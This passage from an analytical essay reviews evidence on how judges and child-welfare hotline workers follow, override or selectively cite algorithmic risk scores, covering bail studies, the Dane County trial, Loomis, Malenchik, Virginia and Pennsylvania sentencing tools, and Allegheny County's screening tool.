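and a positive number means that her overrides did harm. Court records supply the first rate. The second has the same hole as in the table, which the researchers fill in three steps.

1. Judges staff the court day and night in shifts, so which judge a defendant gets depends on when police bring him in. Among people arrested at the same time and place, the judges therefore see similar defendants.
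2. The researchers take everyone with a score at or below some cutoff. Each judge released a different share of this group. They plot that share against the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, draw a straight line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everybody would leave no outcomes hidden, so the line's value there estimates how the whole group would have behaved. For the 84.5% of defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, it was 13.8%.
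3. They repeat this for other cutoffs until they have a figure for every release rate that judges in the city chose. A judge who released 84.5% of her defendants competes against 13.8%. If 17% of the people she released misbehaved, she did 3.2 points worse than the rule.

This result depends heavily on the random assignment of judges. Without it, the researchers could only have calculated a range by assuming the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

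### Most judges lose to the algorithm

Misconduct among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of 15%. After allowing for luck in each judge's cases, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than a lottery releasing the same number of people. When compared with a more sophisticated algorithm, 95% of the judges did worse.

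The average is the most precise of these results, with a standard error of 0.5 points. The 90% figure has a standard error of 6.1 points, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could be anywhere from close to zero to about a fifth. Some judges seem to be better than others, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well. But even the best judges might be no better than the algorithm.

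I would put less weight on the comparison with a lottery, because its standard error is 14.1 and it implies, oddly, that the judges detained safer people than they released. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved. The researchers' line puts the rate for all defendants at 14.7%. For both figures to be right, the detained defendants would have misbehaved only about 9% of the time if released. A judge who added only noise would detain people about as risky as those she released.

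Money bail could explain part of this. The study counts defendants who cannot pay as detained, so detention depends partly on their savings and not only on their risk. The line may also be slightly too low at its far end, because it extends beyond most judges' release rates. The comparison with the algorithm depends less on that end. When the researchers extended the line only to the most lenient judge's release rate and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

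Based on the same 14.7%, the researchers point out that releasing everybody would have produced a lower misconduct rate than the judges' decisions did, while freeing about 1,950 more people a year. That rate is per person released, and the number of people who missed court or were rearrested would still have risen by roughly 170 a year on the same figures.

### What the better judges did differently

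To see what separates good judges from bad ones, the researchers split them into two groups. The "high-skill" group includes every judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm is below 90%, so some of its members are probably worse than the algorithm.

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Hiring managers seem to be different. Angelova and colleagues cite *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), in which Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. A firm in that position might do well to limit overrides, but in the bail court a limit would also block the good judges' overrides.

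Experience, gender, race, party and legal training did not predict which group a judge was in either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only one of eight characteristics to reach statistical significance, and it barely did.

Private information seems to matter more. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the data that the tool had. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so whatever else they were using helped them, while the worse judges did worse than their model.

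Some of the difference comes from how judges used the information in the printed reports. The worse judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to others, and these facts do predict misconduct. Misconduct among the worse judges' releases was 3.5 points above the algorithm's, but the ways they consistently used the information in the report account for only 1.0 point of that gap. The rest looks like inconsistency, with similar defendants getting different decisions.

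In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said that when deciding on money bail they gave less weight to demographic facts, particularly race, and more to mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford.

The better judges also set money bail less often and attached other conditions more often, such as supervision or addiction treatment, so better prediction may not fully explain their results. If supervision keeps people out of trouble, the people these judges released would misbehave less even if the judges were no better at guessing who was risky. Their decisions would still be better, but teaching other judges to read the reports more carefully would not reproduce the gain.

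Another test looks at how judges react after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide, a rape or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case is almost no guide to the defendants who come next. Even so, release rates fell by 5.4 points over the judge's next four shifts before returning to normal. The drop was 5.6 points among the worse judges, and there was none among the better judges. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and barely changed for white defendants.

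Most of the extra detentions were of people whom the tool recommended releasing, and misconduct did not measurably decline. Angelova and colleagues attribute the reaction to vivid recent memories. Fear of blame would produce much the same pattern, because a judge who has just seen another judge's mistake in her own courtroom knows the consequences a visible mistake can have. If fear was the reason, a recommendation to release gave these judges little protection from blame when they most wanted it.

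### Following the tool before an election

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges on the ballot were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, and shortly afterwards their decisions returned to normal. This would be expected if elected judges want protection from blame.

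Misconduct rates changed little, and the researchers conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not lead judges to use the tool more effectively. But the misconduct rate may be too blunt a measure to support that conclusion. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool recommended detention in only about a sixth of cases, and the high-risk people whom judges released misbehaved about 15 points more often than the low-risk people they released. Suppose judges there cut the release rate for high-risk people by 10 points, and the additional people they detained were as risky as the high-risk people they had been releasing. The overall misconduct rate would fall by only about a quarter of a point, which would be hard to detect.

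### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The studies so far relied on randomness in how courts assign judges. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) instead ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. They describe it as the first randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a *signature bond*, which means release on a signed promise to return.

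A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. The same judge decided the cases with and without printouts. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
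|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge chose a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Judge was more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was stricter than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The printout brought the judge's decisions 5.6 points closer to the recommendations but did not change how many people got a signature bond. The judge became stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others. Imai and colleagues saw hints that the printout led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores, but they saw no substantial effect on racial differences.

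Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the trial to test whether the decisions also became more accurate. They count two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then misbehaves, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but randomization lets researchers compare the totals. Let *F* be the share of defendants who got a signature bond and misbehaved, *C* the share who got cash bail, and *B* the share who would misbehave if everyone got a signature bond. Cash bail then went to a share *B* − *F* who would have misbehaved without it, and to a share *C* − (*B* − *F*) who would have behaved.

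- errors = *F* + (*C* − (*B* − *F*)) = 2*F* + *C* − *B*

*B* is unknown, but the last digit of a case number is unrelated to how a defendant behaves, so *B* should be about the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's errors from the other's therefore cancels it out.

In the first year's data on new crimes, *F* was 22.4% without the printout and 21.3% with it, while *C* was 25.2% and 25.6%. On this raw count, errors were just under 2 points lower with the printout, but chance could easily produce a difference twice as large. Using slightly updated data and statistical adjustments, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the printout did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. It also did not make the judge noticeably better at choosing when to override.

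The trial may understate the printout's effect. A judge who sees the printout in every other case could learn to guess the score in the rest, which would make the two groups more alike. The researchers used only each person's first case to reduce such spillovers, and they report evidence consistent with no spillovers.

More surprisingly, the PSA's recommendations alone did worse than the judge, and following them would have meant more cash bail for people who did not need it. No group of defendants had its bail decided by the PSA alone, so the researchers based this comparison on limits they could put on how well it would have done. They could set those limits because the judge was more lenient in most disagreements, so the defendant got a signature bond and his later behaviour is on record. A large language model that the researchers tested in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

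### Why the two courts disagree

Most judges do worse than the tool in the mid-Atlantic city, but the judge does better than the tool in Dane County. Much of the conflict arises because Angelova and colleagues compare judges and the tool at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues do not. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25%.

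This matters most for violent crime, which occurred in about 5% of cases. Even if the PSA had caught every one of those defendants, it would also have recommended cash bail for another 31% who did not need it. The judge could have been wrong about 30% at worst, by imposing cash bail only on harmless people and releasing all the violent ones. The judge therefore had a lower error rate than the PSA no matter which defendants committed violent crimes. By the same measure, a judge who gave everybody a signature bond would have done better than both, with an error rate of only 5%.

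That comparison gives needless cash bail the same weight as a violent crime, which few people would accept. The researchers' method allows other weights, and Imai and colleagues write that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a court gives misconduct enough weight. The trial is good evidence that the recommendations were strict, but much weaker evidence that the judge was better than the PSA at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Testing that would require lowering the share of cases in which the PSA recommends cash bail to 25% and comparing again.

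The results also depend on which judges were studied. Dane County's come from one judge. In the mid-Atlantic city, misconduct rates differed by 6.6 points between judges near the top and bottom of the range, though some of that difference is luck. If Dane County's judges vary as much, the one studied could easily be among the few who beat the score.

The Dane County judge probably also had better private information before deciding. In the mid-Atlantic city, prosecutors almost never attend the hearing, public defenders say little, and the judge has usually decided beforehand. In Dane County, the judge had the police account in every case and sometimes heard useful details from the lawyers.

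### The objection that arrests are only a proxy

All these studies measure judges' performance by missed court dates and new arrests or charges, which are outcome proxies. A judge who looks unskilled may have been pursuing a different goal. For example, she may know that police in one neighbourhood arrest people for trivial offences and reasonably decide not to detain someone over the risk of such an arrest, but the study would count that decision against her.

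Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in the city they studied lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, and that the city explicitly tells judges so. They accept that their approach is hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims.

They found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they split the results by defendants' race, age, education and charge, the figure was at least 74% in every group. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct, so the worse judges were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness.

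These checks address the worry that judges care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, but they address the worry about policing less well. Every version except the one based on missed court dates relies on arrests, and so does the fairness check, which uses the same records to decide which defendants carry the same risk. If police arrest some groups more readily for the same behaviour, the error affects every check that uses arrests.

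The result for missed court dates is therefore the most persuasive, and it agrees with the others. The record treats a man who forgot his hearing the same as one who fled the state, but that gives no reason to think the judges were any better than the algorithm at spotting the one who would flee.

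## Judges who cite, reinterpret or ignore the score

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of misconduct. A sentencing judge must also decide what punishment an offender deserves, and a risk score has no bearing on that. Even so, the highest courts of Wisconsin and Indiana have let judges use scores at sentencing, provided the judge keeps control of the decision.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

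Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", so the judge could still consider them. The judge also received a presentence report, a background file on the defendant. It included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates people's risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that risk scores are not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them in sentencing.

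The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools. The two sentences totaled six years in confinement and five under supervision.

Eric Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected three arguments that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process. One was that he could not check the score's accuracy, because the developer, Northpointe, treats the weights as a trade secret. The justices replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers attached to the report, such as how many times police had arrested him (12), and could argue that the resulting score was wrong. Checking the answers helps a defendant whose file contains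 a mistake, but does little for one whose answers are right and whose score depends on badly chosen weights. Wisconsin had also not yet tested COMPAS on its own population.

Loomis also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The justices agreed that this would be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but not if the judge weighed it with other facts. They noted that the state's corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with such tools in about 10% of cases. Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS takes gender into account. The two sides disagreed about how it does so, but the justices concluded that including gender makes the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender.

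Under the ruling, a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determining factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain other factors that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score has to list these limits and warn the judge that:

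- Northpointe has used trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, Wisconsin has not validated it, and it needs constant monitoring as populations change.
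- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff making decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge seems unable to obey all the limits at once. The judge may consider the score when deciding whether a defendant can live safely under supervision, but not when deciding whether to lock him up. For a defendant in Loomis's position, finding that he can't live safely under supervision amounts to deciding to lock him up.

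### Indiana's more welcoming rule

The Indiana Supreme Court had reached a similar position six years earlier, with fewer misgivings, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The judge sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended. A probation officer had given him 41 points on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), in its high-risk category, and the judge mentioned the high score at the hearing.

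The justices held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and cannot set the length of a sentence. A judge may consider it when deciding how the offender serves the sentence, including whether to suspend part of it and what treatment or probation program follows. One reason they gave was that the officer who fills in the LSI-R makes many subjective ratings, such as how much someone's situation needs to improve, and the judge might rate the same facts differently. They still encouraged judges to use such tools and let each judge decide how much weight to give them.

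That discretion extends to ignoring the score. In a companion case, *J.S. v. State* (2010), a defendant complained that his judge had not treated his relatively low score as a mitigating circumstance. The justices found no error in disregarding it, according to Case Clips (2010), a digest of Indiana appellate opinions. An Indiana judge can therefore cite one defendant's high score and ignore another's low score without either sentence being overturned for that reason.

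### What a sentencing record can prove

Both courts ruled that judges may use scores only if they exercise their own discretion. An appeal court then has to tell whether the judge really did so, usually from the transcript and the file alone.

In Loomis's case, the transcript shows that the judge listed the risk tools among the reasons for refusing probation. At a later hearing, after Loomis had challenged the sentence, the same judge said that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. The judge's statement may well be true, since Loomis had a long record, but nobody could have tested it because it described a hypothetical decision. The defendant also bears the burden of proving, by clear and convincing evidence, that the judge relied on something improper.

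Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The distinction makes sense as a description of a judge's reasoning, but the transcript of Loomis's sentencing doesn't show which of the two the judge did. A judge who would have granted probation without the score could have said the same words as a judge who had already ruled probation out.

The transcript of Malenchik's sentencing was even less clear about how the judge had used the scores. The judge said the sentence was based on Malenchik's character and his "quite high" risk of reoffending, then mentioned the LSI-R, the SASSI (a screening test for substance dependence) and "a number of things that we need to do". The transcript runs these remarks together, and the Indiana Supreme Court acknowledged in a footnote that, without punctuation, it did not know whether the judge had based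 the high risk on the tests or had used them only to list treatment needs. The court upheld the sentence because the judge had cited plenty of other evidence, including Malenchik's criminal history and his being on probation at the time of the offence.

Requiring judges to give reasons besides the score is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because those reasons are often the same facts that produced the score. COMPAS risk scores depend largely on criminal history, so nearly anyone with a high score will have a record that the judge can cite as independent support. The Indiana justices said this duplication does not matter. The requirement might make a difference for a defendant who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has been unsuccessful under supervision. According to Wisconsin's corrections department, such a person will score medium or high for violence even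 without ever having committed a violent offence, so a judge who cited a high risk of violence would have less other evidence for it.

An appeal court can check that the file contains the warnings, that the judge gave other reasons and that the facts support them, but not how much the score mattered. Justice Abrahamson, who also wrote separately in Loomis's case, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Her proposal would make careless citation harder, though a judge could discuss the weaknesses at length and still let the score determine the sentence. She described how the justices, having refused a brief from Northpointe, repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. If the justices did not understand the tool, a standard warning in the file probably won't help a busy trial judge much. Difficulties like this underlie the argument that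 oversight rules can legitimize flawed tools.

### Measuring a score's influence in Virginia

Researchers can detect a score's influence across thousands of cases even when no single transcript shows it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies felony sentencing in Virginia, which introduced a risk score for sex offenders in 2001 and a diversion tool for nonviolent offenders in 2002. The diversion tool predicts whether an offender will be convicted of a new felony within three years, using factors that include age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. If the score is below a cutoff, a box on the cover sheet recommends an alternative punishment, such as probation instead of jail.

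A judge can ignore that recommendation without consequence. The checked box widens the range of sentences that comply with the state's guidelines, so the usual jail or prison sentence still complies. But a judge who goes below the guidelines for someone who scored above the cutoff has to justify it in writing.

The researchers first compared defendants just above the cutoff with those just below it, who were otherwise very similar. Nonviolent offenders just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. So about six in every 100 of them would have avoided being locked up if their scores had been slightly lower. Nobody could identify those six from the transcripts, and a judge could honestly say in almost any of the 100 cases that the outcome would have been the same with a lower score.

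A comparison of eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the tool arrived showed that sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of eligible defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest. Overall, incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, although the state had intended the tool only to divert people. Judges followed 44% of the recommendations to divert, and they seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be stricter. The same could easily happen under Wisconsin's rule, which lets judges use low scores to keep people out of prison but forbids them to use high scores to put people in.

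The sex-offender tool also had the opposite of its intended effect. It could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, but sentences for rape fell by roughly 24% after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from blame for being lenient, and several judges told them as much. They call this the "Willie Horton" hypothesis, after an offender featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. Better information is a less likely explanation, because the tool only ranks offenders and doesn't give their probability of reoffending. But the evidence for the hypothesis is indirect, and sex offenders made up only 3% of the felony cases.

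Some of the choices attributed to judges here are made by prosecutors, because most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence the prosecutor has already negotiated.

### Leniency toward the young

Being under 30 adds 13 points to Virginia's nonviolent risk score, while five or more previous adult incarcerations add only nine, so young defendants tend to score high. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation, and found that they would have locked up many more young defendants than they did.

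| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older ones | Actual | If judges had always followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Judges' overrides prevented almost three-quarters of the potential increase in incarceration. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, on the view that immature and impulsive people are less to blame. Young people are also more likely to be reconvicted, so these overrides look like mistakes when measured against the proxy. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old will probably reoffend and still think that he does not deserve prison.

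Sentencing data cannot prove that judges were thinking about culpability. Some may have believed that prison does more damage to young people, or may have underestimated young people's risk. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) say only that the pattern is "suggestive of alternative objectives". I think culpability is the most natural explanation, because judges have long and openly sentenced young people more leniently. Stevenson and Doleac add that studies such as the bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues may have overestimated judges' prediction errors, since bail judges could also be reluctant to jail teenagers. That reluctance would explain some bail decisions, but it would not justify them where the law allows judges to consider only risk.

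Leniency toward young defendants also leads to more crime later. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and their main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. If age is one of the best predictors and judges decline to act on it, the tool has much less room to reduce crime. Reoffending was also hard to predict, and even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. They found no sign that prison was making high-risk people more likely to offend, which would have hidden a benefit of the tool. Over time, judges appeared to use the scores less.

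Judges used the same discretion in ways that are harder to defend. Statewide, the researchers found no change in racial disparities, although their estimates could not rule out a 12% relative increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts where the tool influenced sentences most, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The higher scores were due mainly to differences in prior incarceration, employment, gender and marital status. Albright reports a similar racial gap at equal scores in Kentucky.

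Full compliance with the score might not have solved this problem. In the simulations, it might have increased racial disparities slightly, though that result was not robust. An agency that restricted overrides to stop unequal treatment of defendants with the same score would also have stopped most of the leniency that judges showed young defendants.

### What Virginia's judges think of the tool

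In a survey of Virginia judges, a strong majority agreed that sentencing should take eligible offenders' risk of reoffending into account, but a sizable minority were very uncomfortable with the goals of risk assessment at sentencing or with its use. One judge paid very little attention to the worksheets and compared using them to consulting psychics. The state offered almost no training, which may help explain why some judges were not fully aware that the tool was available.

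A strong majority also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison, so an override does not always mean that the judge disagrees with the score. A judge may agree that a defendant is low risk and want to divert him, but have no treatment program to send him to. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that judges are more likely to divert low-risk defendants in counties where alternatives such as mental health treatment exist. In 2016, 42% of defendants with low scores received an alternative sentence, about the same share as in the tool's early years, and the figure varied widely between judges. Some of the refusals to divert were due more to county budgets than to judges' views of algorithms.

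### A tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission, about a tool that courts there began using in July 2020. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, calling it "useless", "a waste of time" and "a non-thing".

The state legislature had ordered the commission in 2010 to develop the tool. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public testimonies, nearly all hostile. Critics feared the tool would perpetuate racial bias, and probation officers objected to the extra work. The commission responded by changing the outcome proxy from rearrest to reconviction and removing the most controversial features one at a time. An earlier version showed judges the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The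 final version still calculates a score from 0 to 18, but the judge sees only a small text box that shows "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between.

"Additional Information" is a suggestion that the judge order a presentence report, which might help identify candidates for an alternative sentence. The judge can't tell from the box whether the defendant is among the safest or the most dangerous. Since she never saw the prediction, she may ignore the suggestion without distrusting the prediction.

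Pruss argues that personal distrust of algorithms and fear of automation do not explain why judges ignored the tool. Even firm supporters of risk assessment criticized this one. She identifies three organizational causes:

1. Counties have very different habits about ordering presentence reports. A prompt to order one presumably adds little where judges already order them routinely, and runs against local practice where they seldom do.
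2. The commission's concessions to its critics changed the tool and removed most of what a judge might have wanted to know.
3. Information about the tool did not reach judges properly.

The concessions made the tool less likely to have any effect, harmful or otherwise. Pruss notes that it may still have created hidden work for probation departments, which received no extra state resources for the additional reports, and lengthened pretrial detention for defendants. The projections in a 2019 outside audit were based on judges ordering reports at the rate the tool recommended, so the audit missed the possibility that judges would ignore the prompts.

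Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15, who she thinks probably knew more about risk tools than most judges. This makes her main finding more credible, since judges who know less about the tool are unlikely to use it more.

### Citing a score after deciding

Some judges mention the score when it helps, rather than following or ignoring it. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023. He also interviewed prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts.

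Esthappan describes judges who have to get through heavy caseloads with limited resources, protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and follow the law under public scrutiny. In his account, citing scores selectively to support punitive conditions eased these pressures. A judge worried about releasing someone, for example, can point to a high score as an objective reason for electronic monitoring or cash bail. The word "selectively" implies that judges left scores out when they didn't help justify the decision.

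Selective citation can make a score look far more influential than it is. Suppose a judge ignores the score when deciding 100 cases. She detains 30 people, 15 of whom happen to have high scores, and releases another 20 people with high scores. If she mentions the score only when it supports detention, the transcripts will contain 15 mentions of a high score, each followed by detention. A reader would conclude that she follows the tool, even though it changed none of her decisions. She departed from it in 35 cases, counting the 20 high scorers she released and the 15 other people she detained.

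The defendant is still worse off in such a court, because a judge's hunch is harder for his lawyer to contest in a hearing of a few minutes when a score supports it. The judge can also use the score to deflect blame for the decision without giving up any control over it. Stevenson and Doleac's sex-offender results suggest that judges can use a low score in the same way to defend leniency.

Court staff can also adjust the score. Esthappan cites earlier research in which officers changed the inputs until the tool's output matched their opinion. Such an override leaves no trace in the file, because the recorded recommendation and decision agree. Stevenson and Doleac looked for signs of this in Virginia, such as scores bunching just below the cutoff, and found none.

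Interviews can show what judges know and dislike about a tool, and which reasons they are willing to give a researcher. They are a poor way to measure the tool's effect, because a judge would have to know what she would have decided without it. The judge who told Loomis that his sentence would have been the same without the score was claiming to know this. Judges may also describe their own habits generously. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79% said that they always or often made decisions consistent with a pretrial tool's recommendations, which is higher than Kentucky's bail records would suggest. The survey covered other courts and other tools, so both the figure and the records could be accurate, but only records of those judges' decisions could confirm their answers.

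The Pennsylvania commission's own initial analysis supports Pruss's account, because it found that the tool had no impact on sentencing. To find similar support for Esthappan's account, a researcher would need to count the hearings in which judges had a score but did not mention it.

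## Hotline screening in Allegheny County

Child-abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, need a supervisor's approval to override their risk tool's highest scores, whereas the state's sentencing judges can ignore their own tool without telling anyone.

When someone reports suspected neglect, a hotline worker decides whether to *screen in* the call, which sends a social worker to visit the family, or *screen it out*. She has the caller's account and can look up the family in county records containing hundreds of items. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has also given her a score based on those records. The tool covers neglect, which ranges from inadequate housing to poor hygiene, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. Allegations of physical or sexual abuse go through a separate process with no score.

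### Two models and a label

The original version ran two models on every child named in a call. One predicted whether the child would go into foster care after an investigation, and the other whether someone would call the hotline about the child again. The developers had fitted both models to the county's referrals from April 2010 to July 2014. The tool converted each probability into a whole number from 1 to 20, with about a twentieth of children at each number, as De-Arteaga and colleagues explain. The worker saw only the highest number that any child on the call received from either model.

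If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the call also carried the label "mandatory screen-in", but the worker could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

Workers saw one score that could come from either of two models, so a higher score did not always bring a stricter rule. If a call concerns a boy with a placement score of 11 and a re-referral score of 19, the worker sees 19 with no label and can screen out the call on her own. If a call concerns a girl with a placement score of 18 and a re-referral score of 12, the worker sees 18 and needs approval to screen it out.

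Taking the highest number also made large families look riskier. Scores of 18 to 20 cover about 15% of children, so an only child has about a 15% chance of triggering the label. If the scores of four siblings were unrelated, the chance that at least one would trigger it would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. Siblings share parents and much of the same history, so the true figure lies between 15% and 48%. Gerchick and colleagues call such families "risky by association" in an analysis cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023).

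The county has since changed the cutoffs and how the rule works. Child Welfare Monitor's blog post *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) describes one later version, and the county Department of Human Services' *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) describes another.

| Version | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Placement score of 18 or more: a supervisor must approve a screen-out | No label |
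| April 2023, according to Child Welfare Monitor | 17 or more with a child aged 16 or under: a supervisor must approve a screen-out | Below 11 with no child under 12: the tool recommends a screen-out, which the worker can override alone |
| April 2024, according to the county | The software selects "screen in", and an intake supervisor can override it | 1 to 12 with all children aged 7 or over: the software selects "screen out", and an intake supervisor can override it |

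The two accounts of the low-risk rule differ, perhaps because the county changed the cutoffs in the time between them. The county's document is the safer source on its practice in 2024.

In 2016 a worker needed permission to screen out a labelled family, but not to investigate any other family, even one with a score of 2. The 2024 rule sets a default for low scores as well as high ones, so a family with a low score gains some protection from an unnecessary visit. Workers can also now point to the default if a screen-out goes wrong. The county reports that supervisors override the defaults "regularly".

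### Placement as a stand-in for harm

The developers used foster-care placement as a proxy for serious abuse or neglect. Later descriptions of the tool mention only the prediction of placement within two years, and not the second model, which predicted repeat calls. Dropping repeat calls removes an outcome that depends on how readily teachers and neighbours call the hotline. But placement depends on the agency itself, which decides whom to investigate and helps decide which children to remove.

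Suppose callers report 1,000 families in each of two neighbourhoods, and a child is in serious danger in 100 of the reported homes in each. The county investigates 60% of the calls from one neighbourhood and 30% from the other, without knowing which homes are dangerous, and removes the child from every dangerous home it visits. The county will record 60 placements in the first neighbourhood and 30 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although the danger is the same in both.

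PMC Intelligence Desk (2026), in *The Number That Knocks*, a newsletter that campaigns against these tools, argues that the error then compounds. Past removals train the model, the model directs new investigations, and those investigations produce the removals that train the next model. The loop is plausible, but investigations can also break it. An investigator who visits a family because of a high score and finds a well-kept home adds a non-placement to the records. The amount of distortion in the scores depends on how often a score leads to a removal that would not otherwise have happened, which cannot be determined from placement records.

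The models' input proxies raise a related problem because the county probably has more data on the poorer of two parents with the same troubles. The proxies come from child welfare, public benefits, criminal and juvenile justice, and behavioural health records. The newsletter PMC Intelligence Desk points out that a parent who sees a therapist through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, appears in the data, while one who uses an employer's plan does not. The newsletter goes too far in claiming that the county holds these records only for poor people, since birth and jail records cover people of any income.

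A worker could in principle correct for this, for example if she hears that a mother has been in treatment for years and is doing well. But the tool shows her the score without its inputs, so she cannot tell whether the treatment raised the score or how much to discount it.

### A fault that put wrong scores on the screen

Some time after launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs. Database queries had returned zero even when records existed, so the software could treat a family with a history as if it had none. Most of the resulting scores were correct or close, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to test whether workers notice when a score is wrong, because it would be unethical to give a hotline false scores deliberately.

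The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the worker saw. Their data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out calls without a score, calls that the rules required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation.

| Calls | Share that workers screened in |
|---|---|
| All calls, both before and after launch | About 45% |
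| Recalculated placement score of 18 or more, before launch | 58% |
| Recalculated placement score of 18 or more, after launch | 71% |
| "Mandatory" label on the screen, after launch | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label on the screen by mistake, after launch | 57% |

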